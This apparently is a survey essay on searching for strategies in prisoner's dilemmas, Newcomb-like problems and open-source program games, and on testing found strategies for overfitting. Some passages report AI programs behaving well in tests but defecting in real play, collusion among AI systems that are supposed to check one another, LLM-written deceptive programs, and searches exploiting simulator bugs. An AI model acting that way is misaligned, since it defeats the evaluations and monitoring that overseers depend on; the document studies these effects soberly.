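The important difference from tit for tat is in the third line. When tit for tat has retaliated and the opponent cooperated anyway, it goes back to cooperating, whereas the Gambler keeps defecting and collects 5 points a round until the opponent defects too. If an opponent defects once and then always cooperates, the Gambler forgives it about half the time and otherwise exploits it for the rest of the match. The Gambler came tenth, ahead of every human-designed strategy in the field.

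The leaders nevertheless win few matches. Players who make the same move in a round score the same, and a player who defects alone gets 5 points more than the other, so whoever defects more often wins the match. Two strategies that never defect first always draw, and tit for tat can't win a match because it never defects more often than its opponent.

A player who always defects can't lose a match. In 200 rounds against tit for tat, it wins by 204 points to 199, but two tit for tat players score 600 each. Always-defect won about 162 of its 175 matches but didn't make the top 15 on points. None of the top scorers were among the 15 strategies with the most wins. Prentner (2020), in *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same in a tournament of ten, where a strategy that tries to stay ahead of each opponent by a fixed ratio tied for the most match wins but came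 last on points.

These trained strategies differ from those found in the 11 exceptional runs of 1987, which always defect first. The payoffs are the same, so the difference probably comes from the opponents. A strategy can test an opponent by defecting in round one, cooperating in round two, and then choosing its moves based on the opponent's reaction. Over 200 rounds, this scores one point less against tit for tat than cooperating throughout. It scores 398 points more against an opponent that always cooperates, but 397 fewer against Grudger, which never forgives a defection. Testing therefore improves the total score only if the field has at least as many unconditional cooperators as unforgiving strategies, and Harper and colleagues note that several of their training opponents retaliate harshly.

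### Handshakes and the choice of fitness

Harper and colleagues also trained three strategies to take over a population rather than to maximise points, using what biologists call a Moran process. Strategies reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and each newcomer replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population stays the same size. The process runs until only one strategy remains, and a strategy's fitness is its chance of being that one.

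Two of the three, TF1 and TF2, turned out to use handshakes. A handshake is a fixed sequence of opening moves that lets a strategy recognise copies of itself. The strategy cooperates with any opponent that makes the same moves and defects against the rest.

Suppose the handshake is to cooperate once and then defect. Two copies both defect in round two and cooperate from then on, so each scores 598 over 200 rounds. Against tit for tat the handshake fails, and the handshake strategy scores 206 to tit for tat's 201. In a tournament with one copy of each strategy, it never meets another copy of itself, and it earns about a third of what it could have earned against tit for tat by cooperating. But in a large population split evenly between the two, the handshake strategy averages 402 points a match and tit for tat 400.5. The handshake strategy begins to spread, and each new copy gives the others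 another partner to cooperate with. When almost everyone uses the handshake, a tit for tat player gets 201 points a match while most handshake players get 598.

In the standard tournament, TF1 and TF2 each won more than 135 matches, but neither came near the top on points. The same kind of search against the same opponents had produced the cooperative leaders when fitness was the average score. In small tables, training for points gives the known strategy Winner12, while training for the Moran process gives tables almost identical to another known strategy, Winner21, which is among the top ten for matches won. Fitness can also reward cooperation directly. *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Finocchiaro and Mathias, makes mutual cooperation an explicit objective. Cooperation is less surprising when it evolves under such an objective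 than when it evolves from selfish payoffs.

### Noise

In all these matches the players made the moves they intended. Even a little noise causes trouble for strategies that retaliate. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident. The second accident may restore cooperation, or it may start a run of mutual defection.

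*Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) shows that when two tit for tats play each other with errors, the four possible outcomes of a round become equally common in the long run, however rare the errors are. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. If each move has a 5% chance of flipping, each player averages about 2.29 points a round over 200 rounds, compared with 3 without errors.

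Harper and colleagues ran a second set of 50,000 tournaments with this 5% noise. The winner was DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), which models its opponent and was designed to cope with noise. It came first in at least three quarters of the tournaments and never finished below third. Two strategies trained with noise took second and third place.

| Strategy | Training | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
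| 16-state machine | Without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine | With noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network | Without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Neural network | With noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS | None | 2.857 | 2.573 |

For both forms, training with noise lowered scores by less than 0.05 points in tournaments without noise and raised them by more than 0.12 in noisy ones. A researcher who doesn't know how noisy the real conditions will be should therefore probably train with some noise. This doesn't always help, though, as a Gambler trained with noise came eleventh, behind several strategies trained without it.

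The lookup table that led the tournament without noise dropped out of the top 15 when noise was added. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds of memory are too few to tell accidents from tests, apologies and retaliation. The table's use of the opponent's first two moves may make this worse. There is nearly a 10% chance that noise flips at least one of them, and the table then bases its play for the whole match on a move the opponent didn't choose. Noise also disrupts handshakes. Two copies with a two-move handshake recognise each other only if all four moves come out right, and almost one time in five they don't.

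DBS takes about six times as long to run as the 16-state machine trained with noise, which slows a search that includes it as an opponent. It also has a setting for the expected amount of noise, and with its default settings it does not win tournaments at 1% noise.

In these tournaments the opponents stay the same at every noise level. Ioannou instead evolved a population of state machines that played each other with errors, and cooperation fared much worse. As errors became more common, the machines became simpler, cooperated less and tolerated fewer defections. Above a certain error rate, the population converged on constant defection. Misreading the opponent's move did more damage than making a wrong move. He concludes that the evolution of cooperation is considerably weaker than expected. This is a useful warning for anyone who trains against a fixed list of forgiving opponents.

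### How much the scores prove

The trained strategies had met many of their tournament opponents before. Harper and colleagues report training the top 11 strategies against a subset of the library, mostly using an earlier version that lacked DBS and several other opponents. The training pool could also include strategies that the tournament excluded, such as those that are told the match length and defect in the last round. Harper and colleagues don't count the opponents common to both, but the overlap is clearly large. The tournament therefore mainly shows that the search worked as intended, and is weak evidence of how the winners would do against unfamiliar opponents.

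An average over 175 opponents can also hide poor results against a few of them. If the leading table scored one point less per round against ten unfamiliar opponents, its overall average would drop by only 0.06, and it would still have finished ahead of DBS. Detecting this weakness requires scores against held-out opponents alone.

In 2017, Harper and colleagues claimed to have the best-performing strategies for the game, but their claim applies to one version of the library. They note that the leading strategies sometimes change places as the library grows, since they aren't retrained automatically, so a strategy can lose the lead without anyone having found a better one. A new strategy that wins a different tournament isn't necessarily an improvement. Prentner's strategy, PREDICTOR, learns a model of its opponent during the match and chooses its move by looking two rounds ahead. It won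 his tournament with 2.547 points a round, but none of the 2017 strategies were among its nine opponents. To compare a new strategy with the 2017 leaders, a researcher has to put them all in one tournament, with the library version, match length and noise level fixed.

### What counts as a discovery

Dworman and colleagues called the 1987 result a remarkable achievement because a program had discovered better strategies than people had. This seems fair, at least in that nobody wrote the 11 exceptional strategies and Axelrod didn't expect them. Nobody wrote the 64 entries in the leading table of 2017 either. Harper and colleagues think people are bad at designing complex strategies for this game, with DBS the only human design in the library that consistently does well.

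The search found a combination that worked, but people already knew its ingredients, which included testing an opponent, apologising and holding a grudge. People also decided what the strategies could observe. Dworman and colleagues call this the encoding problem, in which the researcher supplies a clever way of describing the situation and the agents never have to find one. For example, the leading table of 2017 makes good use of the opponent's first two moves, but Harper and colleagues chose to give it those moves. The state machines had more freedom, since they received only the opponent's latest move and had to use their states to remember anything earlier.

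Because the Axelrod library is public, a language model that writes the candidate programs may produce known strategies from memory, as it might with Newcomb's problem. A researcher could compare the model's programs with the library's, move by move, before calling any of them new.

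## What search finds when others copy, predict or read the agent

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program learns about its opponent from the opponent's earlier moves. A one-shot dilemma has none, so the outcome depends on whether the other party copies, predicts or reads the program. Search results are less dependable here because, for the same dilemma and payoffs, a search can select cooperation or defection depending on how the researcher calculates fitness.

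### Meeting a copy

Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and programs that either always cooperate or always defect. Suppose a program meets its own copy with probability r. Otherwise it meets a random member of a population in which a share p cooperates. The average scores are:

cooperator: 3r + (1 − r) × 3p

defector: r + (1 − r) × (1 + 4p)

A copy always makes the same move, so cooperating with it gains 2 points (3 instead of 1). Against anyone else, cooperating loses 2 points if the other player cooperates and 1 point if it defects, which averages 1 + p. Cooperation therefore scores higher when 2r is greater than (1 − r)(1 + p), or

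r > (1 + p)/(3 + p)

For cooperators to outscore defectors, r has to exceed one third when cooperators are rare and one half when nearly everyone cooperates, because defectors then have more cooperators to exploit. Between these values, the population ends up as a mix of cooperators and defectors. At r = 0.4, for example, cooperators spread until they make up a third of the population, and both kinds of program then average 1.8 points.

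The researcher sets r, perhaps without noticing. Millidge's twin dilemma uses the same policy for both players, so r is 1 and cooperation wins. In a tournament of 20 different programs where nobody plays itself, r is 0 and defection wins. Letting each program play itself once raises r only to 1/20.

Rescaling the payoffs can matter as much. In the four-environment suite without its run bit, an agent meets its twin and the fixed defector equally often, so r is one half and p is zero. In raw payoffs, cooperating earns 3 points across the two environments and defecting earns 2. Cooperating gains 2 points with the twin and loses 1 against the defector, but the suite's rescaled scores count the gain and the loss equally, so the two actions tie.

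*Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, connects such pairings to decision theory. Its title refers to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the book behind much of evidential decision theory. Jeffrey evaluates an act using the probabilities that hold given that the agent performs it. A strategy's average score also depends on conditional probabilities, since a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator is r + (1 − r)p, while a defector's is only (1 − r)p. Skyrms showed that correlated pairing can make a strategy spread even if another strategy does better against every opponent. With random pairing, the correlation disappears and defection wins, as a causal decision theorist would expect.

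The programs don't reason about evidence. An unconditional cooperator, for example, has no information about whether it is facing a twin. When a run like this ends in cooperation, the result may reflect little beyond the value of r the researcher chose.

### Recognising a copy

A program that cooperates with its copies and defects against everyone else would beat both simple programs at any r between 0 and 1. Functional decision theorists behave this way in the evolutionary environment of Topper (2020), where they compete against causal decision theorists one game at a time. With the payoffs used here, functional agents earn 3 points from each other and 1 from causal agents, while causal agents earn 1 from everybody. The functional agents therefore never fall behind, and they pull ahead when two of them meet.

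Much depends on the assumption that they recognise each other perfectly. Suppose a functional agent misjudges each opponent with probability e. Two functional agents then average 3 − e − e² points each, and a causal agent collects 5 whenever a functional agent mistakes it for a twin. The functional agents come out ahead only if their share of the population is greater than

e/(2 − 4e − e²)

With a 10% error rate, functional agents need to make up about 6% of the population to do better than causal agents, and with a 30% error rate, about 42%. When the error rate is above roughly 37%, causal agents do better even when almost everyone else is functional. So a few functional agents could die out in a large population, although they would take over if they made no mistakes. An agent that allowed for its own errors could defect until twins became common, but it would earn no more than a causal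 agent during that time.

Topper's contest makes functional decision theory more concrete, which was one of his aims. It is weaker evidence that selection favours the theory, because he decided in advance how each agent would play. An evidential decision theorist with the same information would also cooperate with a twin and defect against a causal agent, so beating causal agents in this game isn't evidence for functional over evidential decision theory.

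### Scoring programs and scoring actions

Program search scores whole programs, while many reinforcement learning methods, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour as rewards come in, score single actions. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out the effects of this difference in dilemmas with a predictor (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*).

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action the policy takes is the best one available, given that the learner has that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable.

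Their version of Newcomb's problem shows why this can be bad for the learner. Box B holds 10 points or nothing, and taking both boxes adds 5. The predictor knows the probability q that the agent one-boxes, and it fills box B with the same probability. The average rewards are:

one-boxing: 10q

two-boxing: 10q + 5

the policy as a whole: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

When the learner one-boxes with probability q = 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 points on average and two-boxing earns 14, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. Both averages fall, but two-boxing still earns 5 points more, so the learner keeps moving towards it until q is 0 and it earns 5 points each time. A search that scores whole programs compares an average of 9.5 points at q = 0.9 with 10 points at q = 1, so it moves towards one-boxing.

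In every comparison, the learner correctly finds that two-boxing scores 5 points more at that value of q, as a causal decision theorist would say. It misses out on points because these comparisons ignore how its policy affects the predictor.

It also has to keep trying both actions. If it stops two-boxing while it still underestimates the payoff from two-boxing, it can go on one-boxing forever. For learners that stop experimenting, Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker theorem, which any deterministic policy satisfies.

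The result also changes if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. With an accurate predictor, the learner finds box B full nearly every time it one-boxes, so it learns to one-box. The behaviour a learner ends up with in the five-line Newcomb function therefore depends on how the function handles random numbers. If the prediction and the choice use separate random draws, the predictor usually fails to predict the learner's occasional experiments with two-boxing, which then pay extra. This never happens if the environment saves time by reusing the predicted answer as the choice.

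Some dilemmas are hard for both kinds of search. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has predicted his policy and chosen a city accordingly. In Bell and colleagues' version, surviving is worth 10 points and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man. Always choosing the same city earns nothing, while tossing a coin earns 5 points on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A common type of learner takes the best-looking action except for occasional experiments, so it can't mix evenly and never settles. A hill climber that considers only fixed answers can't find the coin toss either, and both its candidates score zero.

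Bell and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when playing it against itself is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by being the only one to change. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

### A language model trained on twin dilemmas

A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tests whether this kind of training also changes a language model's opinions. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts that describe a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. In one, two vendors at a fair choose whether to keep the standard price or cut it. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the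 other player loses 1.

At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The experimenters scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far that score was above or below the group's average. If half of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer averages −0.07 points and a defecting one 1.07, so training strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection. If all 16 cooperate, each gets 1 point, but none is reinforced because none is above average.

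Scoring the whole model would have the opposite effect. In this game, a model that cooperates with probability q earns q points on average against another instance of itself, so the highest-scoring model always cooperates. The experimenters graded each answer only against other answers, which in effect set r to 0.

Training converged on defection after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers. When the experimenters then asked which decision theory is correct, the model chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before, in 1,000 samples. On 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory from the DTBench benchmark, the model switched from the evidential answer to the causal one 24 times and the other way twice. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model said yes 18 times out of 20 after training and never before training.

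The effect was smaller when a question mentioned that one-boxing is popular on the internet forum LessWrong. The share of causal answers then rose from 12% to 25%.

The experimenters say they have shown only that the effect is possible. Every training prompt was a twin dilemma, and they chose the grading scheme because it was an easy way to produce the effect they expected. They think the pressure from training would be weaker and noisier in more realistic settings with several agents, and that developers might easily override it. Kimi's earlier training data had also covered both theories, so the experiment only had to make one of them more likely. That is much easier than discovering a theory, as program search is supposed to do. Still, rewarding defection in stories about vendors changed the model's answers to abstract questions, which is striking.

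### Programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the related idea of a program equilibrium in 2004, meaning a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why cooperation becomes stable. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 2 points because the other player's move stays the same. If both players use CliqueBot and one switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects,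 so the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 3.

CliqueBot recognises its copies before the first move, whereas a handshake strategy has to use some of its moves to do so. But CliqueBot is hard for an evolutionary search to build on, because any mutation, even renaming a variable, makes the offspring and its parent defect against each other. The offspring earns 1 point a match while the rest of the population earns 3, so it dies out even if the mutation was harmless or would have been useful later.

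DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") tolerates such changes. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If the proof system never proves anything false, no other program can exploit DupocBot.

DupocBot's behavior against its own copy is harder to work out, because each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let X be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with itself. If a short enough proof of X exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a system can prove that a proof of X would make X true, then it can prove X. So there is a proof of X, both copies find it, and both cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed that this also works when proof length is limited, as long as the limit is large enough.

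Random mutation is unlikely ever to produce a proof search. The fuel-limited programs described earlier, which simulate the opponent, copy its move and cooperate if the fuel runs out, are much shorter, but an opponent can exploit them. If each program passes half its fuel to the simulation, an opponent can waste enough steps to run out of fuel in the simulation, then defect in the real game, where it has twice as much.

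### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so a search won't necessarily end in cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight hand-written programs, including DupocBot, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. They proved mathematically what each pair would do, because running the proof searches would take too long. In their game, a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

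They then let the population change according to replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection:

growth rate of a program's share = its average payoff − the population's average payoff

Every simulated population reached full cooperation, whatever its random starting mix. In most of them, DupocBot survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program called TitForTatBot. These three cooperate with one another, so they earn the same and selection doesn't favour any of them over the others.

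The unconditional cooperators depend on DupocBot to keep defectors out. In a population of just these two, a defector would get 3 points from each cooperator and nothing from each DupocBot, while the others get 2. A defector therefore outscores the others when DupocBot's share falls below one third. Replicator dynamics has no randomness, but in a small evolving population chance alone could lower the share that far.

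Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the other answer to it, 96% of the sampled populations reached full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did. These results are encouraging for cooperation, but the model never adds new programs. It can show which of eight programs survive, but a real search might find a ninth that exploits the survivors.

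### Knowing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues also ask how much a program needs to know about its opponent. Instead of reading the opponent's code, the program receives the probability that the opponent is each of the eight programs. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which measures its caution. Transparency, t, is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

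Cooperation appears suddenly. With α at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Less cautious programs need less information to cooperate. With α at 0.5, the threshold is 0.14, or 0.07 if the information comes from similarities in the source code. With α at 1, cooperation requires full transparency. These thresholds come from eight particular programs and would probably differ in a search that used others.

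The kind of information also matters. Suppose each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other program learns about it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that pure program equilibria (those without random choices between programs) then have the same outcomes as the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. Testing an opponent on sample inputs can have this weakness. If the opponent can tell the tests from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

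Duclaux and colleagues don't see this cooperation as desirable, because they are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation between the programs would be collusion.

### When language models write the programs

People wrote all eight of those programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs instead. They first checked that models could understand such code by asking whether each of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was right 84% of the time.

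In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game. The researchers gave each copy one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. Each program could read the other's code while it played. The models then saw the results and the opponent's program, and wrote new programs. A run had ten of these cycles, and each pairing had ten runs.

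The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Each player earns one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent takes one.

All three types scored best when paired with the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. Programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler from cycle to cycle. They read the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, as the models moved to variants of tit for tat that respond only to earlier moves. Programs for the Coin Game became more complex. One written under the deceptive instruction tried each of its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply, and picked the move with the best result.

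The drop in code reading makes sense, because a player in a repeated game can punish defection without reading anyone's code. For the same reason, the prisoner's dilemma runs are weak evidence about whether models would find something like CliqueBot or DupocBot in a one-shot game, where players can't retaliate later.

For their evolutionary analysis, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoff of each type against each other type. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were each stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

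Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the approximation is loose. Selection acts on three instructions to a language model, not on individual programs. A true program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit. Two ordinary tit for tat programs would fail this test if the players know that the match lasts ten rounds, because a player could switch to a program that defects only in the last round and earn 32 points instead of 30. The other program could prevent this by reading the code and spotting the planned defection, but programs did much less code reading by the later cycles. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that the models may have learned their strategies from the literature.

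### One program for several dilemmas

None of these studies evolved a general decision procedure across several Newcomb-like dilemmas. Topper wrote his agents by hand, and Bell and colleagues analysed learners in one problem at a time. Kimi's training prompts all described the same game, though with different stories. Duclaux and colleagues selected among eight fixed programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner among three instructions. The run lemonhope had in mind in 2019 would have to score the same evolving programs across a whole collection of dilemmas.

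A researcher could easily set up a small run of this kind by adding the transparent Newcomb problem to the four-environment suite. A lookup table would need two more entries, one for seeing box B full and one for seeing it empty. A program that takes both boxes in either case earns $1,000. Changing its entry for the full box to taking only box B raises this to $1,000,000, so a hill climber can find the functional decision theorist's answer in one step.

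A value-based learner that keeps experimenting would instead tend toward taking both boxes, because whenever it sees both boxes full, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one. The scoring method would again determine whether the agent takes one box or both, which is the question the theories disagree on.

Even the hill climber's result would be less impressive than it looks. If the predictor is perfect, a program that leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full never sees box B empty. Its entry for an empty box B therefore has no effect on fitness, and the search may leave it at either value. One of those values would make the agent leave the $1,000 and take only the empty box.

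## Testing whether a found strategy is overfitted

The unused entry for an empty box B is an example of a problem that affects every search. Fitness depends only on what a program does in the training environments, so selection has no effect on what it would do anywhere else. To find out whether a strategy is overfitted, the researcher has to change whatever it may have overfitted to and see whether the score holds up.

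### What a strategy can overfit

The most obvious danger is overfitting to particular opponents. The strategies that beat tit for tat in Axelrod's runs did so by exploiting one of eight opponents. In the 50,000 repetitions of the tournament by Harper and colleagues, the leading lookup table never finished below eighth, but it faced the same opponents every time. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, point out that the whole literature relies on specific strategies in a limited number of tournaments. They evaluated 195 strategies in more than 40,000 tournaments. The best predictor of a strategy's success was how often it cooperated relative to the average or median player in the same tournament, so the right amount of cooperation depends on who else is playing.

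A strategy can also overfit to payoffs and surface features, such as the size of the prizes, the labels on the actions or the length of a match. Glynatsi and Knight conclude that a strategy should cooperate about as often as the median player in standard tournaments, but only a tenth as often when matches end at random. A strategy trained on one kind of match could therefore do badly in the other, even though the payoffs for each round are the same.

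A third possibility is that the strategy is overfitted to the random seeds. In a simple version of Death in Damascus, Death tosses a coin to choose a city, and survival is worth 10 points. If the search uses the same five seeds throughout, and four of them send Death to Aleppo, "stay in Damascus" averages 8 points and "flee to Aleppo" averages 2. Over many new seeds, both average about 5.

Finally, a program can exploit a flaw in the simulator, like the scheduler that read future availability from memory. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand stories of surprises in evolutionary searches, and one of their four categories is evolution exploiting bugs that nobody knew about. They chose the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens. They note that researchers usually treat such cases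 as obstacles, fix the bug and publish nothing about it, so these cases are probably underreported.

| What the strategy may have overfitted | What to change in the test |
|---|---|
| Opponents | Use opponents that played no part in the search |
| Payoffs and surface features | Change the amounts, labels, order of moves or match length |
| Random seeds | Rerun the same environments with new seeds |
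| Flaws in the simulator | Use a separately written simulator, or the real task |

A test can detect overfitting only to the things it changes. If a program gets its payoff by reading the simulator's variables, testing it against new opponents in the same simulator won't reveal the overfitting.

### The circuit that became a radio

The best-known example of the last kind is a genetic algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. It ran on a real circuit board and used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. On a simulated board, it would have evolved an oscillating circuit. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good results in test conditions don't justify high confidence in a system. They think we also need to understand why its algorithm should make good decisions in situations nobody anticipated.

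Bird and Layzell's own account, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, is more useful for designing a test. They wanted ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so Layzell gave partial credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Some circuits earned high fitness by picking up radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The fitness test sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. On an oscilloscope, the experimenters saw the frequency fluctuate rapidly.

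Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some of these oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits didn't oscillate in simulation, which casts doubt on Soares and Fallenstein's assumption that a search in simulation would have produced a working circuit.

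Every circuit ran in real hardware, so the problem was a test bench that let in outside signals, not a faulty simulator. The same kind of check works for both. Unplugging a soldering iron shouldn't affect an oscillator, so when it does, the circuit must depend on something outside its design.

A researcher can similarly change parts of her simulator that are unrelated to the dilemma, such as its variable names or the order in which it runs environments. For example, if she renames `box_b` in the five-line Newcomb function, a program that checks for that variable before taking both boxes will always one-box, and its earnings will drop from $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. The drop is only 0.1%, but the earnings of a program that doesn't rely on such details wouldn't change.

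### Two training environments and four perfect scores

The four-environment suite is small enough to show every way a search can go wrong. Suppose the researcher trains on only the fixed defector and the simulating predictor, and holds out the twin dilemma and the coin-flip box. To get a perfect training score, the agent must defect when both bits are false and cooperate when both are true. This settles two of the four entries in the agent's table and leaves the other two free, so four of the 16 possible tables score perfectly in training.

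| The agent cooperates when | Fixed defector | Simulating predictor | Twin dilemma (held out) | Coin-flip box (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone runs its program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| There are boxes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first rule is right in every environment. "Cooperate when there are boxes" fits the training data because the only training environment with boxes is also the only one that runs the agent's program, but it fails in both held-out environments.

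Hill climbing from "always defect" makes one change, to cooperate when both bits are true. This gives a perfect training score, so the search stops. The resulting table defects against its twin and earns 1 point instead of 3. If the search starts from "always cooperate", it stops at "cooperate when either bit is true", which earns less than it could in the coin-flip environment. If it starts from a random table, the two untrained entries keep their random values, so only a quarter of climbs end at the right rule.

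Adding the twin dilemma or the coin-flip box to the training set would decide between the first two rules. Running the two existing training environments more often, or on a faster simulator, wouldn't help. A preference for short programs would help partly at most, because the first two rules are equally short when written as expression trees, with each testing a single bit.

### How many environments are enough

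For larger sets of programs, a researcher can calculate how many training environments are enough to make a large gap unlikely. Suppose every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher draws m environments independently from some distribution. The gap is a program's average score in those environments minus its average over the whole distribution.

For a program chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a gap larger than g at no more than e^(−2mg²). But a search chooses its program after seeing the scores, so the calculation has to cover every program it might have chosen. There are at most 2^L programs of L bits. The probability that any of them has a gap larger than g is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−2mg²). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for g shows that, with probability at least 1 − d,

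gap ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m))

The ten-instruction programs in the earlier sections are 40 bits long, so L = 40. With d = 0.05, keeping the gap to at most 0.1 requires about 1,540 environments. With ten environments, the formula gives a bound of 1.24, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't be larger than 1.

A held-out test needs far fewer environments. If the researcher fixes the program before drawing the test environments, the test has to cover only that program, so the term with L disappears. About 150 environments then give the same guarantee.

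The bound is pessimistic, partly because it counts programs separately even when they behave identically. A more serious limitation is that it assumes independent draws. Philosophers constructed Newcomb's problem, the twin dilemma and Death in Damascus to make theories disagree, rather than picking them at random from a population of decision problems. Some dilemmas are also variants of others, as the transparent Newcomb problem is of the original. Nobody has specified a distribution from which these dilemmas would be a fair sample, so the true average in the bound is undefined.

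The researcher could write a generator that produces 1,540 versions of Newcomb's problem with different amounts of money. The formula would then apply, but only to further versions from the same generator. *COvolve* (2026), in which a language model writes both the agents and the environments that challenge them, has a similar limit. Its held-out tests, which include MiniGrid puzzles with rooms and locked doors and an unseen town in the CARLA driving simulator, keep the task structure of the training environments. The paper concludes from strong results on these tests that the agents generalised. That is reasonable for new rooms and streets, but the results are not evidence about a different kind of task.

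### The luck of the winner

A search also picks winners partly for their luck. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The top score will on average be about 3.2 standard errors above the programs' true average. For example, if each program has a true average of 0.5 and plays 100 runs scored 0 or 1, the standard error is 0.05 and the top score will be around 0.66. On fresh runs, the winning program will score about 0.5.

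The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten to 4.9 for the best of a million. More runs per candidate reduce it much faster. With 10,000 runs each, the best of the 1,000 programs would score only about 0.516.

In practice, some programs really are better than others. If their true averages vary about as much as the luck in their scores, roughly half of the winner's apparent lead is real. It is therefore normal for even a good program to score lower on a retest.

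A researcher can separate luck from other kinds of overfitting by rerunning the winning strategy in its training environments with new seeds. Suppose the strategy scored 0.66 during the search, 0.60 in this rerun and 0.45 in held-out environments. Lucky seeds account for about 0.06 of the 0.21 drop, and the change of environment accounts for the other 0.15.

### Average performance against all strategies

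If the opponents evolve too, a program's fitness depends on which other programs are in the population, so rising scores don't show that the programs have improved. In *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008) proposed measuring a strategy by its average result against all the strategies in the game.

They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with strategies that remember one round. There are only 32 of these, so a computer can play them all. If players can also choose an intermediate level of cooperation, there are 59,049, and with four levels there are about 17 billion. For games that large, Chong and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample of N test strategies. Chebyshev's inequality limits the error:

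probability of an error of ε or more ≤ R² / (4Nε²)

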